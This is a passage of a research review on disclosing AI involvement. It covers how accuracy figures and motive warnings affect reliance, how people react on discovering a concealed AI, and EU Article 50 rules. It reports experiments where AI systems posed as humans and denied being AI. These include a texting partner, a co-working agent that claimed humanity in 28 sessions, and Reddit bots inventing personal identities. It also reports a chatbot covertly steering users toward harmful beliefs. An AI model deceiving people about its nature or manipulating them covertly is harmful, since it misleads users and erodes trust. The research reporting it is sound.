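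Participants' expectations seem to explain this. On average, they thought the AI would be right in three cases out of five, whichever advisor they had. The 60% figure therefore matched their expectations, while 20% and 40% fell short of them.

Bhattacharya and colleagues say that revealing the weakest advisor's quality restored people's performance, by which they mean performance relative to people's own first guesses. Participants ended up 5 percentage points below their first guesses without the information and 0.4 points above with it. But final accuracy was similar, at 26% without the information and 25% with it. The group without the information had made better first guesses, at about 31% compared with 25%, before either group had heard of the AI. This difference was not statistically significant, but some of the apparent loss could have occurred because that group's first guesses were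 lucky. The evidence that disclosure made people rely less on a bad advisor is solid, but the evidence that it made them more accurate is much weaker and comes mainly from the medium advisor.

Disclosure also did not reduce under-reliance. People whose advisor was 60% accurate got only about 37% of their first guesses right, so they would have done best to adopt all of its guesses. Because they seldom switched, only 46% to 48% of their final guesses were right. Their average confidence in their own guesses was about 60%, the same as the advisor's accuracy, so they saw no reason to defer. Disclosing an advisor's accuracy can help people only to the extent that they know their own accuracy.

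An accuracy figure also doesn't help people tell which answers are right. For that, an AI would have to indicate how sure it is of each one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made better decisions when the AI's confidence differed more clearly between its right and wrong answers.

The 80% advisor from the worked example illustrates the benefit. Suppose it marks two-thirds of its answers "sure" and the rest "unsure", and that 95% of the sure answers and 50% of the unsure ones are right. A person who follows 90% of the sure answers and 50% of the unsure ones gets 74% of the disputed questions right. Someone who follows the same share of advice overall (77%) but ignores the marks gets 66%. The marks help only because right answers are marked "sure" more often than wrong ones. An AI that sounds equally sure of every answer helps people tell good advice from bad no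 more than an identity label does.

### Revealing a motive

Advice can be bad because the advisor is mistaken or because someone wants it to mislead. An accuracy figure helps with mistakes. A warning about a motive is meant to help with misleading advice, but an advisor with a motive may still give good advice.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed the model to persuade them of the view most economists hold and to remain truthful. Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message added information about the politics of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him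 with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, which is 28% less than without a warning. Among people who had agreed strongly with a misconception, 34% of those given no warning dropped it completely, compared with 22% of those given the stronger one.

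The chatbot in this experiment gave good advice, at least judged by what economists agree on, so the warning made people less accurate. Warned participants wrote more and argued more against the better-supported view, even though a warning should encourage that kind of scrutiny. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test a chatbot that defended misconceptions, so we don't know whether the warning would have reduced its influence even more. If the warning cut the effect of true and false claims by the same 28%, it would be reducing reliance in general, as in the worked example.

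Democrats and Republicans also got opposite warnings about the same model. An AI's opponents can easily claim that it is biased, and people seem to respond to the claim whether or not it fits the advice they receive. A vaguer notice saying that models have biases and that AI companies try to correct them reduced persuasion significantly less than either partisan warning.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested a financial motive, with advice that could be right or wrong. Investors first decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two providers of the same fund. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. The first is better for somebody investing 45 units each time, because (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8. The second is better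 for somebody investing 100, with 91.2 against 89.2. Market movements don't change which provider is better, so there is always one right answer, but few people will see it at a glance.

A chatbot running GPT-5 mini had the amount and the fees, along with instructions to promote one randomly chosen provider. Some investors were told only that the advisor was an AI. Others were told that their bank provided it and that the bank, played by another participant, would get a bonus depending on which provider they chose. A third group got advice from another participant who could earn the same kind of bonus. Without advice, 64% chose the better provider.

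| Chose the better provider | Advisor promoted the better one | Advisor promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest mentioned | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, bank's interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Human, own interest disclosed | 80% | 49% |

The chatbot steered people toward the better or worse provider with about equal ease, and disclosing the bank's interest made almost no difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, disclosure kept an estimated fewer than one in 100 investors from choosing it, though the confidence interval extends to about 9 in 100.

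Investors were no better at telling the first chatbot's good recommendations from its bad ones than they would have been if they had ignored it and chosen for themselves. They followed it 87% of the time when it was right and 66% when it was wrong, a gap of 21 points. Without advice, people chose the better provider 64% of the time and the worse one 36%, a gap of 28 points.

The effect may have been weak partly because the disclosure told investors that the bank had an interest but left out the most useful information, namely which choice would pay it. By contrast, the campaign chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment lost half of its effect when people could read its instructions, including its aim. But knowing which choice an adviser favors may not be enough. Greubel and colleagues cite a study by Salvi and others in which chatbots made people choose more sponsored products, and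 openly marking the products as sponsored did not significantly reduce this.

Even telling people plainly that the AI intends to persuade them may have little effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs, and one group heard beforehand that it would try to persuade them. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, about 1.8 less than in the standard version. The uncertainty interval for this difference runs from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more, so the announcement could have removed about half of the AI's effect or none of it. Because the AI was arguing against conspiracy theories, a large reduction in its effect would mostly have left people with less accurate beliefs.

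*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a small general lesson in AI literacy helps people resist political persuasion by AI, but this resistance, too, protects them only when the persuasion is misleading.

In one study, hidden persuasion changed people's views less than open persuasion did, even though people have no reason to be on guard against a hidden motive. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people chatbots to use for eight weeks. One version quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21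 percentage points.

The open conversation was about the policy throughout, whereas the AI could make its hidden arguments only after the user mentioned the policy, which some people may hardly ever have done. The results therefore don't show that openness makes an AI ten times more persuasive. They do show that an open attempt to persuade can still work very well, and that secrecy doesn't guarantee much influence. How people react if they later learn of a hidden motive is a separate question.

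### Confidence in one's own answer

People who can't judge the advice can still follow it mainly when they are unsure of their own answers. This works only if they tend to be unsure when they are wrong. Judging by their averages, the participants who read the game-show transcripts mostly lacked this skill, since they were about 60% confident but right far less often.

Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld ran an experiment with 440 people, described in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026). After a short conversation with another player, participants decided how much money to give that player and predicted how much they would get. They rated their confidence, saw what was supposedly an AI's estimate, and made a final prediction. The researchers had set the estimate above or below each participant's own prediction, and no AI had analysed the conversation.

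Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among participants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. People who know when they are likely to be wrong can therefore be selective about advice even if its label does not indicate its quality.

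The advice may also have weakened the confidence people need to tell good advice from bad. Participants were less confident after seeing it than before, and the drop was larger among those who rejected it. Someone can therefore keep a good answer but become less sure of it, which a measure of reliance would record as no influence. If that doubt carries over to the next question, the person may follow advice they should have rejected.

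We can't attribute the drop to the AI label, however, because every participant saw advice labelled as AI. The same disagreement from a human might have lowered their confidence just as much. There was also no group without advice, and simply being asked twice might have made people less confident. The larger drop among those who rejected the advice may also have another explanation, because participants chose whether to accept it. People who moved towards the estimate had settled the disagreement and could feel reassured, while those who kept their answer still faced a number that contradicted it.

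## What happens when a concealed AI is discovered

Someone who has been talking to an AI without knowing it may find out later from a slip in the conversation, a news report or the company that runs the AI. This differs from learning that a partner they knew was an AI had a hidden aim, or that a person or organisation they dealt with secretly used AI, though these unpleasant surprises are easy to confuse.

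People's reasons for changing their minds depend on what they discover. Discovering a hidden aim to mislead them is a direct reason to doubt the advice. Learning that the partner was an AI is much weaker evidence about whether the advice was right, though it discredits anything that depended on the partner being human, such as a claim to have had the same illness. A colleague who secretly used AI is still responsible for the work, so discovering this mostly raises doubts about the colleague's honesty. We therefore can't use the fall in reliance after one of these discoveries to predict how far it would fall after another.

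### Learning that the partner was an AI

There is little direct evidence on what happens when people discover a concealed AI, because most concealment experiments finish taking measurements before they reveal it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) gives the usual reason for withholding this information, which is that telling participants beforehand that AI had altered some of the posts would have changed the judgement being measured.

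Researchers could ask the same questions again after the explanation, but the answers would be hard to interpret. Participants who have just learned that the experimenters misled them may distrust the experimenters, or may lower their ratings because they think they are supposed to.

The seven-day texting study in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* nearly measured the effect of discovery. At the end of the week, before the 22 participants knew that one of their two partners was an LLM, they reported trusting the LLM more than the human (p = .007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection, and was not significant for reliability (p = .076). Participants also sent the LLM more than twice as many messages as the human.

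On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The LLM persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four). The partners recommended different apps and gave different reasons, so trust may not explain all of the gap.

The researchers then revealed that one partner was an LLM. One participant had suspected this and asked, but believed the denial. "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," the participant said afterwards. The trust scores date from before the reveal, so they show how much trust a concealed AI can gain, but we don't know how much of it would have survived.

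The judge–advisor procedure would suit a proper test of how discovery affects reliance. Everyone would get the same numerical advice over many rounds. One group would know from the start that it came from an AI, a second would think the advisor was human until learning the truth halfway through, and a third would think so throughout. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the second half the first group gave the advice a weight of 0.35, the second 0.25 and the third 0.40. Knowing about the AI from the start would then have lowered reliance by 5 percentage points, and finding out late would have lowered it by another 10. Without the group that knew from the start, researchers could easily mistake the whole 15-point drop for algorithm aversion.

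### Learning that a known AI had a hidden aim

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, measured how people responded to an AI with a hidden aim, before and after the aim was revealed. The 488 participants asked the AI for advice on an everyday subject. They all knew it was an AI, but not that the researchers had told it to steer them towards a harmful belief. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

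In a study of 488 people, 238 began seeing warnings in the chat window after the AI's third reply. The warnings flagged manipulative passages and named the aim they might serve. The other 250 saw an ordinary chat. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the harmful claim rose by 15.3 points without the warnings and by 3.3 with them.

After participants had rated the advice on scales from 1 to 7, the researchers revealed the AI's aim and asked for the same ratings again:

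| | No warnings: before → after the reveal | Warnings: before → after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was accurate | 4.91 → 3.93 | 3.76 → 3.15 |
| It was well-rounded | 4.54 → 3.66 | 3.20 → 2.73 |
| It was biased | 4.30 → 5.28 | 5.55 → 5.85 |
| It was helpful | 4.74 → 4.09 | 3.70 → 3.29 |
| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24 → 3.63 | 3.23 → 2.81 |

When people who had seen no warnings learned the truth, their intention to act on the advice fell by 0.61 points to 3.63. This was still higher than the 3.23 among people who had seen warnings but had not yet been told the full truth. On all five questions, the unwarned group judged the advice more favourably after the reveal than the warned group had before it. Finding out afterwards reduced intended reliance less than finding out during the conversation.

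The unwarned group may have judged the advice partly by beliefs the AI had already changed. Some of the advice may also have been sensible whatever its purpose. But the two groups learned somewhat different things, since the warnings pointed out manipulative passages one by one and the reveal was a single announcement.

These ratings are stated intentions, and participants gave the second set right after reading that the AI had manipulated them. Some may have rated the advice lower because they thought they were expected to, in which case the true change would be smaller than 0.61. Participants rated the harmful belief itself only before the reveal, so we don't know whether the 15-point shift disappeared once they knew what the AI had been trying to do.

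The reveal may also have affected trust in AI generally. Smith and colleagues asked about AI assistants at the start of the study and again after the reveal. Among people who had seen no warnings, belief that AI assistants are honest about their intentions fell from 5.03 to 4.52, willingness to act on an assistant's advice without checking it fell from 3.29 to 2.99, and belief that assistants give useful advice fell from 5.26 to 5.04. Their doubts about AI's honesty seem to have grown more than their doubts about its competence. But Smith and colleagues didn't ask these questions between the conversation and the reveal, so we can't tell which of the two caused the changes.

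Learning the AI's aim beforehand can also protect people. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, reading the campaign chatbot's instructions before the chat halved its effect, although only 79% of those who got the instructions correctly recalled this afterwards. The in-chat warnings had a larger measured effect, with 78% less movement towards the harmful belief, but they drew on the AI's own plan for each reply, which real warnings would lack. When Smith and colleagues asked an LLM to spot the manipulation from the text alone, its judgements hardly agreed with those of human readers.

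### Learning that a person or organisation secretly used AI

There is more evidence about secret use of AI, and some of it compares admitting the use early with being exposed later. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans four social media posts about antibiotics, strep throat, skin cancer and hearing loss from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. Some participants saw a label on every post stating that AI had generated or edited it. Others saw a denial that AI was involved, or no mention of AI.

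A last group saw the posts without any label and then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for posts like these and had decided not to tell anyone. The posts were real CDC posts, made without AI as far as the researchers knew. The AI labels and the story of hidden AI use were therefore false, but everyone judged the same posts.

The early labels lowered the credibility of the posts by 0.18 points on a 7-point scale. Exposure of the concealed AI mainly damaged people's opinion of the CDC. They rated the agency 0.50 points less trustworthy after exposure than after an early label, and also less transparent.

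Long and colleagues also report that AI disclosure lowered trust in the CDC by 0.18 points. If this figure averages the two early-label groups and the exposure group, and the groups were equally large, the early labels cost the agency almost nothing:

(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.51) / 3 ≈ 0.18

This fits the researchers' own conclusion that early disclosure hurt the messages and left the reputation of the source intact.

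The claim that people with an early label learned 17% less is probably too strong. The figure appears to be a drop in the odds of answering a question correctly. Participants got about 79% of the questions right on average, and 17% lower odds would reduce that to about 76%, a difference of about a quarter of a question out of eight.

The exposure differed from the early labels in more than its timing. It came from journalists, who accused the CDC of deliberate secrecy, and it concerned the agency's general practice. The experiment had no group that heard the same news from the CDC itself, so it can't show how much a late admission would help. It also doesn't show whether people would still follow the health advice, because they rated the posts before reading about the exposure.

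*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on individuals and firms, with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, participants had less trust in people who disclosed that they had used AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives some of the figures. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

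Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the use of AI, for instance with an AI detector. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to a lack of legitimacy, meaning that people think it improper for someone in that role to use AI. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

These experiments measured trust in the person, which may differ from reliance on the work. A client may think less of a designer and still use the logo. But older research on companies suggests that who reveals bad news can affect choices as well as trust. In three experiments reported in *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013), bad news hurt a company less on both measures when the company revealed it than when a third party did. The bad news was not about AI, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

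People who admit to using AI lose less trust than those who are caught, but those who keep quiet and are never caught lose none, which gives people a reason to hide it. In The Conversation's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that employers could make disclosure compulsory and enforce it with tools such as AI detectors, because the threat of exposure encourages people to comply. However, detectors also flag text that people wrote themselves, and an honest employee who was wrongly flagged would lose as much trust as someone caught hiding AI use.

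### The Reddit experiment

An experiment that caused a public outcry in April 2025 shows how people can react outside the laboratory. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 comments. The researchers tailored replies to people's likely age, gender, ethnicity and politics, which other language models had inferred from their earlier posts.

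The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed some personal identity or experience.

The researchers disclosed the experiment to the forum's moderators in writing on 17 March, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Trust came up repeatedly in the roughly 1,500 comments that users left under the announcement. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, wondered whether people using the forum would "trust that they aren't engaging with bots."

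The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* reports that the moderators complained to the university and asked it to stop publication, discipline the researchers and apologise publicly. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level."

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the ethics committee later planned stricter reviews and wanted future researchers to consult online communities first. The researchers decided not to publish.

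None of this measures reliance, since a person can be furious about the deception and still find the argument convincing. Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their view, which gives a rough measure of persuasion, and the AI accounts earned some. Measuring how discovery affected reliance would have required asking the users who awarded those deltas, afterwards, whether they still held their new views.

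We also can't tell which part of the experiment people objected to most. They learned all at once that the commenters were AIs, that their life stories were invented, that the researchers had profiled users, and that nobody had asked for consent. Human commenters who invented a rape victim's story would probably have caused an outcry too. People who comment on such an announcement are also likely to be angrier than those who read it without commenting.

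As Gilbert's question suggests, people who discover one hidden AI may start to doubt the humans around it, a harm that measures of trust in the AI wouldn't capture. People interviewed for *PeerPen* (2026), a paper on an AI tool for writing replies in online mental health communities, raised the same worry. They expected that posters who knew about the tool would wonder whether anyone had really read their posts, even when a reply was entirely human. The interviews can't show how common such doubts would be, but the predictions are believable, given that people in the team chats run by Yan and colleagues mistook more than a quarter of their human teammates for AIs.

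### Whether trust recovers

Evidence on repairing trust after discovery is even thinner, and most of it comes from neighbouring situations.

The Zurich researchers apologised twice. In their first message, they admitted that they had broken the forum's rules but argued that the study was important enough to justify it. In the second, quoted in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they regretted the discomfort they had caused and promised never to publish the results or use the data again. The second apology was much closer to what the moderators wanted, but we don't know whether it restored any trust. Reddit was considering legal action by then, which may have made the apology look less sincere.

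An explanation might help if people imagine that the AI did more than it did, but the results so far are mixed. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less even when they said that they had used it only for proofreading or that a human had checked its output. Long and colleagues found no advantage in the label "edited by AI" over "generated by AI". But they also cite work by Altay and Gilardi in which the penalty for AI-labelled news headlines disappeared once readers saw a definition that made the AI's limited role clear. All of these explanations came with the disclosure, whereas someone who explains only after being caught has already given people a reason not to believe the explanation.

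Good performance can restore reliance on an algorithm after a mistake. In the flood-defence task by Leffrang and colleagues, people gave the algorithm's forecasts less weight after one very bad forecast, but later gave them more weight again. They had doubted its accuracy, and each good forecast was evidence of accuracy. People who discover a concealed AI may instead doubt the honesty of whoever deployed it, and accurate advice does little to show that nothing else is hidden. Good performance might therefore restore reliance on questions where people can check the answers, but leave them wary where they can't.

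Ober notes that the penalty for using AI could fade as the technology becomes more familiar. That would make AI use less embarrassing to admit, but it wouldn't necessarily make people more forgiving of a lie about it.

### Weighing disclosure against the risk of discovery

Disclosure has a cost that arrives immediately, while concealment has a larger cost that may never arrive. A company that cares only about its own losses would compare the cost of disclosure with:

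expected cost of concealment = chance of discovery × cost of discovery

Suppose a company with an AI adviser loses €5 per customer if it discloses the AI, because some people then use the service less, and €25 per customer if it conceals the AI and customers find out. Both figures are invented.

| Chance of discovery | Expected cost of concealment | Cost of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €2.50 | €5 |
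| 20% | €5 | €5 |
| 40% | €10 | €5 |

The company does better by disclosing the AI if the chance of discovery is above 5/25 = 20%. This chance grows with time. At 2% a month, it reaches 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22% after a year, so a company that would gain from hiding the AI in a one-month campaign could lose by hiding it in a permanent service.

The experiments don't provide realistic values for these losses. In the CDC study, an early label lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points, and exposure lowered trust in the agency by about 0.50 points. Dividing the first loss by the second puts the threshold at 36%, but converting both to standard deviations first puts it at 62%. Neither figure means much, because losing a point of credibility for a post is not equivalent to losing a point of trust in an agency.

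The evidence is better on how likely customers are to discover the AI themselves. People rarely recognise an AI that is trying to pass as human, and asking it may not help. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, the researchers put five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", to three LLMs playing the human partner, 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the partner was an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that AI systems often disclose what they are in ordinary use, but much less often when playing a role and almost never under instructions designed to prevent it.

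A company that hides its AI well therefore faces a greater risk of exposure from employees, journalists and regulators than from suspicious customers. Experiments on secret AI use suggest that exposure by third parties is also the most damaging, and a single news report can reach every customer at once. In the example, the average loss per customer stays the same, but the company faces a small chance of losing €25 on every customer at the same time, which could put it out of business.

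The company's calculation also leaves out other people's losses. If a discovery also makes customers warier of honest services and costs those services €10 per customer, the total loss is €35 per customer, and concealment is worse than disclosure overall once the chance of discovery exceeds 5/35 ≈ 14%. At 17%, the company would still conceal, because its own expected loss is €4.25 and disclosure costs €5, but the expected loss to all the services together would be €5.95.

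## What disclosure means for AI agents

An AI agent answers questions and also takes actions, such as editing a document, buying something or negotiating a price. Its user normally knows that it is an AI, but the colleague who shares the document or the shopkeeper who receives the offer may not, and telling one of them does not inform the other. The colleague needs to know in order to decide how much work to leave to the agent, and the shopkeeper in order to decide whether to deal with it and on what terms.

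### Co-workers

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, had 2,234 people create ads for a think tank's annual report, each working with either another person or an agent running GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes, a chat window and a shared workspace, and the teams produced 11,024 ads. The agent could do everything a person could except submit an ad. The researchers instructed the agent to write casually and pretend to be human, and told participants only after the task whether their partner was a person or an AI.

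| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ads per person | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Ads per team | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Partner's share of the text | 50% | 58% |
| Identified the partner correctly | 57.4% | 94.5% |

People paired with an AI agent each made 50% more ads than people paired with another person, but two people together still made more ads than one person and the agent. No one in the experiment worked alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the agent's help and how much from not having to agree with a second person. The ads made with the agent had better text and slightly worse images. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, those made with the agent and those made by two people performed about equally well.

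Ju and Aral measure delegation by the partner's share of the text, which was 17% higher with the agent than with a human (58% against 50%). The 50% doesn't measure how willing people are to delegate to a human, because the two shares in a human pair always add up to 100% and so average 50%, even if one person writes everything.

Nearly everyone with an AI partner recognised it as an AI. Recognition sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8, compared with 0.12 in Yan and colleagues' team chats, where the AIs also had instructions to pass as human.

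An agent that does visible work is probably easier to recognize as an AI than one that only chats. This agent inserted text in large blocks, while people type a few letters at a time. It also had instructions to consult its partner before every action, which few human colleagues would do.

But the 94.5% figure is somewhat generous. Participants rated their agreement with the statement that their partner was an AI from 1 to 7, and Ju and Aral counted every answer of 4 or higher as a belief that it was. Someone who had no idea and chose the midpoint therefore counted as right if their partner was an AI and wrong if their partner was human. Also, about a fifth of the people with an AI partner didn't answer the question.

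In 97 of the 1,258 sessions with the agent, the participant asked about its identity or named an AI system such as ChatGPT. In its first reply, the agent admitted that it was an AI in 37 of these sessions, claimed to be human in 28 and evaded the question in 32. Of the people who got a false claim and answered the survey, 96% still thought their partner was an AI. In the week-long texting study, by contrast, the one participant who asked the LLM about its identity believed its denial.

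### What recognition changed

Ju and Aral describe recognition as an amplifier, because people who recognised the agent adapted more strongly to working with it. In their main analysis, recognition went with more messages, a larger share of messages about the task and, less clearly, more delegation. But that analysis compares the effect of a correct guess about an AI partner with the effect of a correct guess about a human one. The direct comparison among people with an AI partner, which appears in the appendix, is less impressive:

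| | Recognised the AI (954 people) | Did not (56 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the text | 59.5% | 52.6% |
| Messages about the task | 56.2% | 53.6% |
| Share of the AI's text that people kept | 74.4% | 76.5% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. With only 56 people in the second group, the data are compatible with recognition lowering delegation by about 2 percentage points or raising it by about 16.

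More importantly, nobody assigned recognition at random. Someone who delegates a lot sees more of the agent's writing and has more chances to recognise it as an AI, so delegation could cause recognition. Ju and Aral add that people who are comfortable with AI may spot it sooner and know how to use it. The agent's instructions to ask questions and prompt a silent partner may also explain some of the extra messages, whether or not people believed it was an AI.

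Ju and Aral don't estimate directly how recognition affected the ads, but we can get a rough idea from two of their results. Among people with an AI partner, going from no delegation to complete delegation went with text ratings 0.30 points higher on a 7-point scale and with 1.38 fewer ads. Recognition went with about 7 percentage points more delegation. If both links were causal, the effect of recognition through delegation would be:

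0.07 × 0.30 ≈ 0.02 points of text quality

0.07 × (−1.38) ≈ −0.10 ads

Both are tiny. Recognizing that a partner is an AI could affect the work in other ways, for instance by making people check the text more carefully, but nothing here suggests that a label would have changed these ads much.

Seeing the agent's work seems to have mattered more. The agent's share of the text was 6.6 percentage points higher in the three minutes after someone first praised its work than in the three minutes before. Human partners showed no such increase after praise. This is also only a correlation, since people praise a partner when the work is going well. But it fits the earlier finding that people adjust their reliance when they can see results.

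Disclosure might help people who work with other humans more than people who work with agents. If agents always identified themselves, the absence of a label would be good evidence that a partner was human. About 43% of the people with a human partner thought, or half thought, that it was an AI, and they sent fewer messages than those who knew their partner was human. The suspicion may not have come first, since a partner who hardly replies may also seem more like a machine.

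How good depends on how many agents comply. Suppose half of all partners are agents and 90% of the agents disclose what they are. The chance that an unlabelled partner is human is then:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%

If only half of the agents disclose that they are AI, the chance falls to 67%. A company can label every agent on its own systems, so this benefit is easier to get inside a workplace than on the open internet.

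A proper test would give everyone the same AI agent and tell only half of them what it is, as Ju and Aral themselves propose. The test should also include human partners, with and without a label, to measure how much the suspicion of being an AI hurts them.

### People the agent contacts

Someone who gets an unexpected call has less reason to cooperate than a colleague with a shared task, and can easily hang up. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by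 more than 79.7%.

This percentage is relative to the undisclosed chatbot's sales. If 20 of every 100 customers buy from that chatbot, about 4 will buy once it identifies itself (20 × 0.203), while 5 will buy from an inexperienced worker. Disclosure therefore took the chatbot from matching the good salespeople to doing slightly worse than the inexperienced ones.

Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They found it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though it followed the same highly structured script. Luo and colleagues report that hang-ups do not explain the result.

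Disclosing the chatbot later in the call reduced the number of lost sales. This helps the seller, but it may work only because customers learn they are talking to a chatbot after they have become interested or made up their minds. To test whether late disclosure respects the customer's choice, a study would have to offer customers a chance to reconsider and count how many take it. Purchases also don't measure whether customers decided well, since a customer loses nothing by turning down a product they don't need.

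The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its chatbots predate today's LLMs, which people often rate above human advisors when they can see or guess that the advisor is an AI. Luo and colleagues also found a smaller disclosure penalty among customers with prior experience of AI, and far more people have that experience now. Both suggest that disclosure would have a smaller effect today. But people still dislike unwanted sales calls, and experiments on written advice don't show how people would respond to one. Researchers need to repeat the calls with a current LLM agent.

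Booking an appointment is also very different from making a sales call, because the agent brings the business a customer. A restaurant owner who hangs up on a booking agent loses the income from a table.

### Messages that a person writes with AI

Many people use AI to help write messages that they send themselves. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) studied such messages in two trust games played for real money. The second player wrote a message to win the first player's trust, and the first player read it before deciding how many of 10 points to send. About half of the writers had access to suggestions from a version of GPT-3.5 and could accept, change or ignore them.

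In the first game, each of the 602 readers learned either that the writer could use AI, that the writer could not, or only that the writer might have used it. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they sent (p = .068) or how much they said they trusted the writer. The amounts sent were about four times as likely under a model with no difference between the groups as under one with a difference, which is modest evidence that there was none.

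In the second game, 493 readers each saw eight messages. Disclosure again made no detectable difference. Readers sent slightly less in response to messages written with AI (p = .023), whether or not they knew AI had been used, so they seem to have reacted to the wording. In an exploratory analysis, they also sent less when the AI had written more of the message.

These labels gave readers little information because they showed that writers had access to AI, but not how much they had used it. Most writers with access used it for either very little of the message or nearly all of it. A label such as "AI wrote 90% of this message" might have had more effect. The undisclosed group in the first game also knew that AI might be involved, so the experiment did not compare disclosure with complete concealment.

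Writers with AI spent less time on their messages and so won more trust per minute. Disclosure did not remove this advantage in the second game. The writer gets all the saved time, though Purcell and colleagues call the advantage a gain in efficiency. The reader benefits only if the message helps identify partners who will return the money, and the reported results don't cover whether it does.

Dvorak and colleagues found a clearer loss of trust when ChatGPT would decide how much to return. People may care more about who makes the decision than about who writes the message. This is only a guess, because the two experiments used different games and labels, but it would be easy to test by giving one group AI-written messages and another group AI decisions. It also wouldn't apply to every setting, because Schilke and Reimann found that people lose trust in professionals who admit to using AI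 even for limited help.

### The rules in December 2026

The main European rule on disclosure is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Its first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Some police work is exempt.

The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms. A July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, did not delay it. Systems already on the market got extra time only for the separate duty to put machine-readable marks on generated content, which they had to meet by 2 December. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

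The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the rule applies to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence, negotiate or buy things. Such an agent must tell the people it deals with that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If its provider can't know in advance whether it will deal with people, the agent should identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be doing so. It should also remind its own user that it is an AI at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

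The duty to name the person represented has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose the AI. The first paragraph of Article 50 mentions only the AI, and the guidelines are not binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union would ultimately decide whether an agent that says only "I am an AI" has broken the law.

The European Commission considers one prominent notice before the first interaction enough in most cases. It expects reminders in riskier cases, including financial and health advice, and wherever people need to keep control of an agent's actions. An AI must also say that it is an AI when someone asks. A line in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough.

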